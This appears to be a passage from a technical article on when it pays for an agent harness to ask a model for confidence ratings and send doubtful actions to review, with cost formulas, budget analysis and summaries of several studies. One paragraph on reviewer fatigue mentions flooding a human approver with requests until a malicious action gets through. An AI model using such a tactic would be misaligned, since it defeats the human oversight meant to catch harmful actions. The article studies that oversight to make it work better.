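A user who is waiting for a reply may notice the delay more than the price. At Qwen3-32B's speed, a ten-token rating takes half a second, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 49 seconds, or 41 minutes over 50 checks. Commercial services may be faster, and Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Anthropic's half-price batch service returns results too late for a check that holds back an action, but it would suit an audit of past ratings. A harness could hide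 some of the delay by running a harmless search while it waits for the rating, but it can't make a payment before the rating arrives. Zhang and colleagues warn that sudden pauses for reflection may make AUQ unsuitable for live conversation.

Human attention is usually much more expensive than tokens. Suppose a person looked at every run with a rating below 90%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 62% of runs failed on average. Halfway through a run, this threshold caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail. Out of 100 runs, a person would have to look at about 93, including 33 of the 38 that were going to succeed. At the end of a run, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of its alarms were right. That means about 54 reviews, 6 of them unnecessary. (These counts are rough because they combine averages over several models and benchmarks.)

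If each review takes five minutes, reviewing the false alarms from halfway through takes nearly three hours, compared with about half an hour for those at the end. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, reviewing one false alarm costs $5, about twice as much as 50 separate checks with reasoning.

False alarms may also make the reviewer worse at catching real errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions and tires as more arrive. In this model, sending the person more actions made the system safer up to a point and less safe after that. An attacker could flood the reviewer with requests until they approved a malicious action. The result depends on how the model represents fatigue, and the paper presents it as a reason to run a study with people, not as a substitute for one.

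In the same paper, human reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases, as risky or not. They agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so reviewers may also disagree about which alarms are false.

### Whether asking changes what the agent does

Having to state a doubt might make an agent more careful or distract it from the task, but there is little evidence either way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, keeping the ratings and explanations in the agent's history without any reflection barely helped on household tasks, and in a simulated web shop it raised success only from 29.3% to 31.4%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The plain agent also produced confidence ratings, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of keeping old ratings in view rather than the effect of being asked for them. The ratings themselves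 changed more, and the calibration error of the final rating on household tasks fell from 0.306 to 0.109.

DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded less often on household tasks when Matsnev had it rate how incomplete the request was. This is the clearest sign of harm, but the prompt also told the agent to question the user whenever the rating was high, so the rating alone may not have caused the drop.

A harness can avoid the issue by asking in a separate call and keeping the answer out of the agent's history. The agent then never sees the question, so the check can affect its behaviour only if a low rating triggers something. In the 50-step example, asking separately costs 57 cents instead of 3.

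## When a check is worth its cost

In the 50-step example, a separate check costs one to five cents per step, depending on how much the model reasons. Whether the check is worth that depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much a wrong action and a review each cost, and how well the ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, and a review costs $R$ and repairs any error. If an action has a probability $p$ of being right, running it without a review costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Reviewing it costs $R$ whether or not it was wrong. The review is therefore cheaper when $R < (1-p)L$, or

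$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{L}$$

If an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, the harness should review every action that has less than a 90% chance of being right, because the expected loss from each of those actions is more than $5. For example, an action with an 80% chance of being right has an expected loss of $10, while one with a 95% chance has an expected loss of only $2.50 and isn't worth reviewing.

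The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a system can reject an input instead of classifying it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best way to choose which inputs to reject. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the system should reject whenever its most probable answer has a probability of $1-c$ or less. Here $c$ is $R/L$.

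*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting differs from case to case. An agent needs something similar because its errors differ so much in cost. If a wrong payment could lose $5,000, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the agent's confidence is below 99.9%. If a failed search wastes only ten cents, a $5 review is never worthwhile because it costs more than the error it could prevent. So when the agent is 97% confident in both, a harness can send the payment for review and let the search run.

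If a review fixes only a share $r$ of errors, it saves $r(1-p)L$ and the threshold falls to $1 - R/(rL)$. If each error costs $50, a $5 review that fixes half of them is worth doing only when $p$ is below 80%.

The probabilities don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on. With a threshold of 90%, rating a decision at 93% does no harm if its real chance of being right is 98%, but does harm if the real chance is 70%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. A harness could likewise use one threshold for file edits and another for database queries if the agent's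 ratings are more reliable for one than for the other.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth the amount by which it lowers expected cost, compared with the best the harness could do without it. Suppose 20% of an agent's decisions are wrong, and an error still costs $50 and a review $5. Acting on every decision without review costs an average of $10 per decision, while reviewing every decision costs $5, so without a check the harness should review everything.

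A check might mark 75% of decisions "high", of which 6% are wrong, and 25% "low", of which 62% are wrong. The harness then acts on the high ones, at an average error cost of $3 each, and reviews the low ones at $5 each. The average cost per decision is 0.75 × $3 + 0.25 × $5 = $3.50. That is $1.50 less than reviewing every decision, so the check is worth using if asking costs less than $1.50 per decision. A perfect check would send only the wrong decisions to review, at an average cost of $1, and would be worth $4.

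In general, let $e$ be the overall error rate, and let the check sort decisions into groups, where group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the decisions and has an error rate $e_k$. The value is

$$V = \min(eL,\,R) - \sum_k w_k \min(e_k L,\,R)$$

A check is worth nothing if its answers don't separate right decisions from wrong ones. Every group then has the same 20% error rate, so the harness reviews them all and the cost stays at $5. The rater that gives 70% to every decision has this problem, however well calibrated it is.

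A check can also discriminate and still be worth nothing. If 15% of the "high" decisions and 35% of the "low" ones were wrong, the overall error rate would still be 20% and the AUROC would be 0.62. But both groups would be wrong more than 10% of the time, so the harness would have to review them all anyway. The check in the example has an AUROC of 0.83, and even its value depends on the stakes:

| Cost of an error | Act on everything | Review everything | Use the check | Value of the check |
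|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $20 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $2.15 | $1.85 |
| $50 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| $100 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |

When an error costs less than about $8, even decisions the agent rated low aren't worth reviewing. Above about $83, even those it rated high are worth reviewing, because a 6% chance of losing that much costs more on average than a review. The check is most useful when errors are moderately expensive, and its value peaks at $25, where acting on every decision without review costs the same as reviewing them all.

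The price of the check matters more when errors and reviews are cheap. Suppose an error costs 50 cents instead of $50, and the review is a 5-cent call to another model instead of costing $5. The value of the check also falls by a factor of 100, from $1.50 to 1.5 cents. On Fable 5.2, writing a confidence number alongside the action costs about 0.06 cents per step and would easily pay for itself. A separate call without reasoning costs 1.1 cents and would barely pay for itself. A separate call with 1,000 tokens of reasoning costs 5.1 cents and would lose money unless it gave much better ratings.

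### When the alternative is to do nothing

Sometimes no reviewer is available, and the harness can only run an action or drop it. Dropping a wrong action costs nothing, but dropping a right one gives up its benefit. Subramani and colleagues built a score for tool calls, the expected tool-calling utility, around this choice. In its simple form, a correct call that the agent runs earns 1 credit, a wrong one loses $\ell$ credits, and a dropped call earns 0. Running the call is worthwhile if $p - (1-p)\ell > 0$, or

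$$p > \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}$$

The score is the average number of credits per call when the harness follows this rule. Subramani and colleagues used three levels of risk. A wrong call loses a ninth of a credit at low risk, one credit at medium and nine at high, which gives thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%.

They used the score to test MICE, a method for estimating a model's confidence. MICE converts the model's intermediate layers into text, measures how similar each layer's text is to the final tool call, and feeds these similarities and the token score to a small trained classifier. It needs access to the model's internals and doesn't ask the model to state its confidence. The tests covered 750 requests and three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

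At low risk, all the methods did about equally well, since running every call was close to optimal. At medium and high risk, MICE did better than token scores that the researchers had recalibrated on past calls. Calibration error alone would not have shown this advantage, because MICE's was no better. For Llama3-8B, the strongest version of MICE had an error of 0.040, against 0.039 and 0.041 for the two recalibrated scores.

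### Calibrate-Then-Act

A harness can also give the agent the probabilities and costs and let it work out what to do. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this on three tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The simplest task was a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or first open one to check, and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The optimal strategy is to commit as soon as one box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely box. When given the probabilities, the model followed this strategy in 94% of cases with reasoning but only 20% without it. Without the probabilities, it followed the strategy in 23% of cases even with reasoning, but it then lacked information that the strategy requires.

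The second task is closer to a confidence check. The agent answers a factual question from memory or retrieves a passage first, which again multiplies the reward by $\gamma$. If it has a probability $p_{\text{direct}}$ of being right from memory and $p_{\text{ret}}$ after retrieval, it should retrieve when

$$\gamma\, p_{\text{ret}} \ge p_{\text{direct}}$$

The model was right 57.8% of the time when it always retrieved. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, it should therefore retrieve whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is below about 29%.

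Ding and colleagues estimated that chance by asking the model how confident it was and correcting its answer with a curve fitted on other questions. The correction reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. They then put the corrected probability into the prompt.

| | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
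| Agent decides, no probabilities | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides, given probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the agent choose whether to retrieve. The probabilities added only 0.010 on 1,000 questions, but they made the agent more sensitive to the cost of retrieval, so it retrieved more when the cost was low and less when it was high.

In the third task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one aspect of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked, and each option reduced the reward. A small model used the file's name to estimate probabilities for the format. Without these probabilities, the agent always ran a test before first trying its code, regardless of which option reduced the reward more, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) didn't change this. With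 them, it sometimes tried the code first, but less often when running code reduced the reward by more relative to testing. The reward rose with the probabilities, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it. The second comparison is fairer because both trained agents had learned from the same files.

### Doubt and the value of a review

The threshold rule, which selects the least certain decisions for review, works well if every error costs the same and a review fixes them all. Otherwise, it may select a decision that matters little over one that matters more. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of the wording of an error message, where a bad choice costs $2, and 97% sure of a database change, where a mistake costs $1,000. Reviewing the message saves 80 cents on average, and reviewing the database change saves $30.

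Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, makes this distinction precise for a system that generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a judge model scores highest. The judge's confidence is its margin $m$, the gap between the top two scores. A review would replace the chosen answer with the best one. Let $q(m)$ be the chance that the judge has chosen wrongly when its margin is $m$, and $d(m)$ the average loss in quality when it has. The average gain from a review is then

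$$G(m) = q(m)\,d(m)$$

Landesberg calls a judge confidence-calibrated if a larger margin means it is more often right. This is weaker than usual calibration because it only concerns order. A judge is value-of-information calibrated if a larger margin means a review would gain less. Landesberg's proposition is that the first property doesn't imply the second. As the margin grows, errors may become rarer but more serious, so the product of their frequency and severity can stay flat or even rise.

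Landesberg found roughly this pattern on 5,000 chat prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge, GPT-5, was right slightly more often when its margin was larger (a correlation of 0.063), but the margin had almost no correlation with the gain (−0.033). Reviewing the quarter of prompts with the smallest margins gave an average quality of 0.796, against 0.795 for a random quarter and 0.834 for the best possible choice. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and the top score was tied for 99% of the prompts, so the margin hardly varied and could identify little. The experiment is therefore weaker support for the proposition than its derivation from the formula.

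Asking the judge for a range worked better. On 500 of the prompts, Landesberg had it give a 95% confidence interval with each score. Reviewing the quarter with the widest intervals gave a quality of 0.808, against 0.798 for a random quarter and 0.836 for the best choice. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time. Their width had little correlation with whether the judge was wrong (0.08) and more with how bad an error was (0.34). It might therefore help if an agent's harness asked how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is, though Landesberg's results only cover judges of chat answers.

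A review may also fail because the reviewer can't solve the problem. OS-Kairos gained far less from handing its doubtful steps to GPT-4o than from handing them to a person. If the agent doesn't know which colour of shirt the user wants, a second model probably won't know either, and $r$ in the threshold formula is close to zero.

### Who should apply the rule

Calibrate-Then-Act leaves the final decision to the agent. Alternatively, the agent can supply only a confidence rating, which the harness compares with a threshold. This is safer if agents don't reliably act on their own ratings, as several experiments suggest.

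In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer hard questions or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost an amount stated in the prompt, up to 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100. The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

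The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from −0.795 to −0.115 (after scaling for the size of the penalty). But all ten scores stayed below zero because the confidence ratings were far too high, so every model would have done better by never answering.

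Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared confidence with three kinds of action in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- **Betting.** The models gave their confidence in future events and then bet up to $100 at the odds of a prediction market. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Most of the models had bet sensibly on a coin toss, so they understood the task.
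- **Searching.** The models could answer trivia questions directly or use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was close to zero.
- **Yielding.** A user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. Here the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities and repeated sampling, so this result isn't about stated confidence.

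The market odds might explain part of the betting result, since a model could reasonably revise its opinion after seeing them. But moving part of the way towards the odds would justify a smaller bet, not a bet on the other side. Better calibration didn't reliably make the models more consistent either, as the average correlation between the two across the experiments was only 0.17.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline closely followed their stated chances of success.

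The difference may come partly from how the researchers asked about confidence. Barkan and colleagues had the model write its chance of success and its decision in the same reply, so the model could base its decision on that estimate. Pal and colleagues asked for confidence separately from the action. They also found that open models yielded more consistently when they had to end their first answer with a confidence percentage. Consistency rose by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

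The two studies also had different standards for consistency. Barkan and colleagues calculated afterwards which threshold best fitted each model's decisions at each level of profit so far. A model can pass this test with a threshold that is wrong for the stakes. One that always requires 80% confidence would pass, although 50% is enough to break even on these contracts, and so would one that accepts nearly everything, because a very low threshold predicts its decisions well. Because the stakes were fixed at $1, the experiment couldn't show whether a model would raise its threshold when errors became more expensive. The models in Wang and colleagues' tests failed to do this.

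A third possibility is that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, ratings on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference. Stated confidence followed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

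If Kumaran is right, an agent's stated confidence is closer to a readiness to stand by its answer. It would then match decisions similar to standing by an answer, such as accepting a contract, better than it matches bets and searches. The agent's willingness to go ahead would also be poor evidence that its confidence rating is correct, because both could come from the same mistaken readiness.

The harness should apply the rule when the choice is simply between acting and reviewing. The rule needs only one comparison, it raises the threshold when the stakes rise, and an engineer can inspect and change it. Leaving the choice to the agent makes more sense when there are many possible next steps, as in the box puzzle, where the agent also has to decide what to check.

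Someone still has to give the harness the costs of errors and reviews, but rough figures may be enough. In the example with $5 reviews, any estimated error cost between about $8 and $83 leads to the same policy of acting on the high ratings and reviewing the low ones.

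## Choosing which decisions to check under a fixed budget

In the example with $50 errors and $5 reviews, the harness checked every decision and reviewed every one that got a low rating. A quarter of the ratings are low, so reviews cost an average of $1.25 per decision. If each check costs 50 cents, the policy costs an average of $1.75 per decision, or $70 for a task with 40 decisions. With only $44 to spend, the harness has to leave some decisions unchecked or some low ratings unreviewed.

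Let $x_i$ be 1 if the harness checks decision $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $z_i$ record in the same way whether it reviews the decision. Let $L_i$ be the cost of an error, and $e_i$ the chance that the decision is wrong, given everything the harness knows about it, including the rating if it asked for one. A check costs $c$, a review costs $R$ and repairs any error, and the budget is $B$. The problem is then

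$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i z_i\, e_i L_i\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i (c\,x_i + R\,z_i) \le B$$

The first sum includes only reviews because a confidence rating alone doesn't fix a decision. A check justifies its share of the budget by helping the harness choose a better decision to review.

### Limits on asking and limits on reviewing

A budget can limit how often the harness asks for a rating or how often a low rating may trigger a review. A rating alongside each action costs a fraction of a cent, so the harness can ask at every step and spend nearly all of the budget on reviews. A fresh reviewer that opens files itself costs about 50 cents, so 40 of those reviews would use $20 of the $44. Questions to the user may need a separate limit, because a user may be willing to answer only three per task, however little each one costs.

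It also matters whether the limit is an average or a hard cap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, distinguish the budget, which is the most an agent may use, from the cost, which is what it actually uses. Checking 25 decisions triggers 6.25 reviews on average and costs $43.75, but if nine ratings happened to be low, the bill would be $57.50. Under a hard cap, the harness would have to stop spending before the bill got that high. If it checked every decision from the first step, it would typically run out of money around step 25, leaving the last 15 steps unchecked.

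### Forty decisions and $44

As before, 20% of decisions are wrong, or 8 out of 40. If the harness checked all 40, 10 would get a low rating and 30 would get a high rating. On average, 6.2 of the low-rated decisions and 1.8 of the high-rated ones would be wrong.

| Policy | Checks | Reviews | Errors caught, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review decisions at random | 0 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Check all 40, review low ratings while money lasts | 40 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
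| Check 25, review every low rating | 25 | 6.25 | 3.9 |
| Check all 40 at 1 cent each | 40 | 8.7 | 5.4 |

Checking everything does worse than checking 25 decisions because the harness can't afford to act on all the answers. In general, if a share $f$ of ratings are low and a share $e_f$ of the low-rated decisions are wrong, then checking $n$ decisions catches

$$\min\left(nf,\ \frac{B-cn}{R}\right) e_f$$

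errors. The first term in the brackets is the number of low ratings and the second is the number of reviews that the remaining money can buy. They are equal at $n = B/(c+fR)$, or $44/1.75 \approx 25$. Past that point, each further check takes money away from reviews. At 1 cent per check, the limit on asking disappears, and only the price of reviews keeps the harness from following up every low rating.

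Under a tight budget, a decision also has to be less likely to be right before it is worth reviewing. At 50 cents per check, the best policy in the table prevents about $194 of losses for $43.75, or $4.43 per dollar spent. A $5 review therefore has to prevent at least $22 of losses to be a good use of the money, so the threshold for a review falls from a 90% chance of being right to about 56%. A decision with an 80% chance of being right has an expected loss of $10, so it would be worth reviewing with unlimited money but not under this budget.

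### Where to put the checks

So far it hasn't mattered which 25 decisions the harness checks, because all the decisions were alike. Checking every second step would cost $35 and catch 3.1 errors, as many as checking 20 steps chosen at random.

Which decisions are checked matters once errors differ in cost. Suppose 10 of the 40 decisions are payments, where an error costs $170, and the other 30 are searches and small edits, where it costs $10. The average is still $50. Checking 25 decisions at random prevents $194 of losses, as before. Checking only the payments and reviewing those with low ratings prevents $264 for $17.50. The remaining $26.50 is best spent on reviewing payments with high ratings, which brings the total to $318. Checking a search or small edit would lose money, since the check and any review it triggers would cost $1.75 on average and prevent $1.55 of losses. Reviewing payments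 without any check would prevent $299, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which actions are expensive to get wrong, which the harness can often determine from the type of action.

A cheap signal can also narrow down which decisions get the expensive check. Suppose again that every error costs $50, and that the ratings written alongside the actions flag 20 decisions as doubtful, including 7 of the 8 errors. Using the 50-cent check on those 20 leaves $34 for 6.8 reviews, which catch about 5.3 errors, compared with 3.9 without the cheap signal. This assumes that the mistakes in the two signals are unrelated. If the same model produces both, they may well give high confidence to the same wrong decisions, which would reduce the gain.

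A single check at the end costs only 50 cents and can cover the whole result, but it comes too late to stop a payment made at step 20.

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, compared several of these policies on 500 coding tasks. A review in their experiments means that the agent proposes several alternative actions for the same step and a model picks one. They began by choosing the steps by rule, with no confidence score, for an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7:

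| Steps reviewed | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that fix the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps of the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Reviewing the closing steps succeeded on the most tasks and cost the least. The differences in cost are much clearer than the differences in success, because the largest gain over no reviews was only five or six tasks out of 500, each policy was run once, and results without reviews varied by about 1.4 percentage points from run to run. The costs of the last two policies exclude the separate model that sorted steps into phases.

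They then trained a small 4-billion-parameter model to score each action the agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. The harness therefore scores every step but reviews only about 3.4% of them, or 1.6 per task. The score comes from a separate model rather than the agent's stated confidence, but the budget works the same way.

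With MiniMax as the agent, the best version raised the success rate from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the baseline cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Having the agents' own models review every step cost 3.35 and 3.99 times the baseline and barely changed the success rate. The MiniMax result may be slightly inflated, because Zou and colleagues chose its threshold on 202 of the same 500 tasks. They reused one of the MiniMax thresholds for DeepSeek without further tuning. They counted the small model as free, although it reads the agent's history at every step, so these figures include the cost of the reviews but not of running the small model.

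More reviews can make the agent worse. On the 202 tasks, one version of the small model scored 68.5% without reviews, 72.3% when it triggered reviews at 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% with reviews at every step. A reviewer that picks among similar actions will sometimes replace a good one. In another test, the agent's success rate fell by more than five points when it had to propose varied alternatives and knew that a verifier would choose among them. Zou and colleagues suggest that producing alternatives disrupted the agent's usual way of exploring and fixing the code.

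Asking at every step also wastes money if the answers only become informative late. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs and asked the model at every turn how much more budget it needed, or whether finishing had become impossible. Stopping a run when the model answered "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In runs that went on to fail, the models still mostly predicted success after 60% of the budget was gone and answered "impossible" only in the last fifth, so most of the earlier questions would have given no useful information.

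### When only the order of the ratings matters

If the harness has a fixed number of reviews and gives them to the decisions with the lowest ratings, lowering every rating by 20 points doesn't change which decisions it reviews. Neither does any other correction that preserves the order of the ratings. Dong and colleagues confirmed this for the system that retrieves passages when its token score is low. In one setting, a correction fitted on past answers cut the calibration error from 0.646 to 0.031. But such corrections changed no decisions on new questions in any of the 50 combinations of setting and signal they tested, because they had chosen each threshold by its position among past scores.

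A harness has to run the first action before it has all 40 ratings, so it needs a threshold set in advance to decide which decisions to review. It can set one from past ratings without knowing which past decisions were right. To review a tenth of decisions, it sets the threshold at the rating below which a tenth of past ratings fell. If a new task is harder than the past ones, more ratings will fall below the threshold and the budget will run out early.

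Calibration matters again in several situations:

- **Fixed cost ratios.** A rule that reviews everything below 90% because an error costs ten times as much as a review depends on the actual number.
- **Different stakes.** The harness then has to multiply the chance of an error by its cost. Suppose the agent rates an edit at 90%, with $50 at stake, and a database change at 98%, with $200 at stake. The expected losses are $5 and $4, so the edit gets the review. If the real chances are 80% and 90%, the losses are $10 and $20, and the database change should have got it, even though the ratings were in the right order.
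- **Different biases.** If the agent is overconfident about queries but not about edits, a separate correction for each changes the order of the combined list.

The gain from a good order has a simple form. Let $D_i$ be the benefit of reviewing decision $i$, and compare a chosen set $S$ with a random set of the same size. Dong and colleagues show that choosing adds, per decision,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}[i\in S],\, D_i)$$

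In the 40-decision example, reviewing the 10 low-rated decisions catches 6.2 errors, while reviewing 10 at random catches 2. The difference is 4.2 errors, or 0.105 per decision across all 40. This equals the share of decisions reviewed times the difference between the error rate of low-rated decisions and the overall error rate, 0.25 × (0.62 − 0.20).

The same effect explains the 7.5-point gain that Dong and colleagues found on one set of trivia questions, before counting the time for the trial answer. The budget allowed an average of half a passage per question. The simple rule gave a passage to a random half of the questions, while the confidence rule gave one to the half with the lowest confidence scores. The gain was about a third of what a perfect choice of questions could have achieved.

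Once the budget allowed at least one passage per question, most of the benefit disappeared in the settings where passages rarely spoiled a right answer. When the budget covers every question, choosing can add at most the smaller of two rates, how often retrieval corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. On those trivia questions, retrieving five passages corrected 34% of answers and spoiled 4%, so choosing could add at most 4 points to always retrieving. With passages from a large Wikipedia index, the rates were 15% and 13%, and choosing by confidence still gained about 5 points. A harness with enough budget to review every decision therefore benefits from confidence ratings mainly if its reviews do harm, as they did for some of the coding agents.

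The scores were also much better at predicting which questions needed a passage than how many they needed. Among answers that changed, AUROC for whether a first passage would help or harm was 0.63 to 0.74. For going from one passage to five, it was 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance. A harness that uses ratings to choose between a quick review and a thorough one may have the same problem, so its developers should test separately how well the ratings predict whether a decision needs review and how thorough that review should be.

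### How much better ratings can add

If the harness makes $k$ reviews and a share $q$ of them find an error, a better ranking can catch at most

$$\min(k,\ \text{number of errors}) - kq$$

more. In the example, checking all 40 decisions leaves money for 4.8 reviews, of which 62% find an error, so perfect ratings would catch 1.8 more.

*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit and tests it on single facts that language models had extracted from documents, rather than on an agent's steps. The researchers simulated the reviews, assuming that each one repairs the fact completely. Of the 8,440 facts that GPT-4.1 extracted and the researchers could verify, 69% were wrong by the benchmark's labels. The table shows how many errors an auditor would find by reviewing 10% or 30% of the facts under different rankings.

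| Ranking | AUROC | Errors found in 844 reviews | Errors found in 2,532 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5 | about 585 | about 1,755 |
| Token score | 0.631 | 772 | 2,144 |
| GPT-4.1's stated confidence | 0.792 | 808 | 2,314 |
| A second model's check | 0.846 | 840 | 2,507 |
| Perfect order | 1 | 844 | 2,532 |

Ranking decisions by stated confidence found far more errors than choosing at random, and more than ranking by the token score. With 844 reviews it was so close to perfect that a better ranking could find at most 36 more errors, but with 2,532 reviews that limit rose to 218.

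The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled facts. Adding the second model's check to its inputs raised AUROC from 0.879 to 0.930. With a budget of 10%, the classifier then found 8 more errors, which could be due to chance, but it found 27 more at 20% and 71 more at 30%. The gain at 20% is small compared with the 1,355 review decisions that the new ranking changed, of which 670 were improvements and 643 made things worse.

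The check used 672 tokens per fact. At the 20% budget, it helped as much as about 28 extra reviews would have, so it used about 199,000 tokens for each review saved. If nearly all of these are input tokens, they would cost about $1.60 at Fable 5.2's full price, which is less than a $5 review. At the 30% budget, each review saved took 69,000 tokens, or about 55 cents.

The check doesn't always help when there is room for improvement. On new documents, it helped with facts from GPT-4.1 at both larger budgets. With facts from a Qwen model, it clearly helped only at 30%, even though there was more room for improvement at 20% than with GPT-4.1. A new rating changes which decisions get reviewed only if it moves a decision across the cutoff, so better information about decisions far from the cutoff has no effect.

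The benchmark's labels also limit these results, because other language models judged that the documents supported 16% to 21% of the facts labelled wrong. The high error rate is another limit. Errors would be harder to find with an agent that is wrong only 20% of the time, so a better ranking could be worth more there.

### When one review affects later decisions

The formulas above treat decisions as separate, but an agent's steps build on each other. A review may put the agent back on track for the rest of the task, or it may fix one step and the agent may go wrong again at the next.

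In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama agent that had to find objects in a simulated house from ambiguous hints. At any step, the agent could hand the decision to a stronger model, but its average number of requests per task was capped. They trained another model to estimate the chance of success from each state, and first tried having the agent ask for help whenever that chance was low. With about one request per task, the agent succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% when it asked at random.

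They attribute this to the agent repeatedly switching between the two models. The stronger model took one good step and the estimated chance of success rose above the threshold, so the weaker model took over again and soon got into trouble. Asking for help where the situation looked worst did not account for what would happen afterwards.

Their solution puts a price $r$ on each request. Success earns 1 and every request costs $r$. The researchers ran the agent on training tasks with help at random steps and counted how often each state led to each other state, with and without help. Dynamic programming then works backwards through this table to find the best policy. In simplified form, the agent should ask when

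$$\Delta p > r\,\Delta M$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much asking now raises the chance of success, and $\Delta M$ is how many more requests it leads to, including later ones. The calculation also gives the expected number of requests per task. If that is above $C$, the researchers raise the price and run it again, which takes minutes and no new data. Finally, they train a model to imitate the policy so that it can handle states outside the table. The price $r$ plays the same role as the $4.43 per dollar in the 40-decision example, because it makes a request compete with every other use of the budget.

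| Policy | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 30.0% |
| Ask when success looks unlikely | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| Ask at random | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| Policy from dynamic programming | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Ask at every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With 40 test tasks, the difference between the last two policies is only two tasks, and the lead over asking at random is six. The expected number of requests was a rough estimate of the actual number. For the policy in the table, the expected number was 0.8 and the actual number was 1.0, but with a lower penalty per request, they were 1.1 and 2.2. A harness with a strict limit would therefore still need to count requests and stop at the limit. The method also needs many recorded runs with and without help, which may be expensive when the help comes from a person.

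Reviewing an early decision can also help less than expected. In the audit by Lin, Chen and colleagues, many facts may refer to the same person or place, so correcting that shared entry can repair several facts at once. But ranking entries by their chance of being wrong times the number of facts that use them left 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points more errors on new documents than reviewing single facts, because many of the facts were also wrong for another reason. Counting only the facts that a correction would fully repair avoided the problem. Similarly, if a coding agent reads the wrong file at step 3 and then makes a faulty edit at step 10, correcting step 3 may not fix the result.

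### A budget of questions to the user

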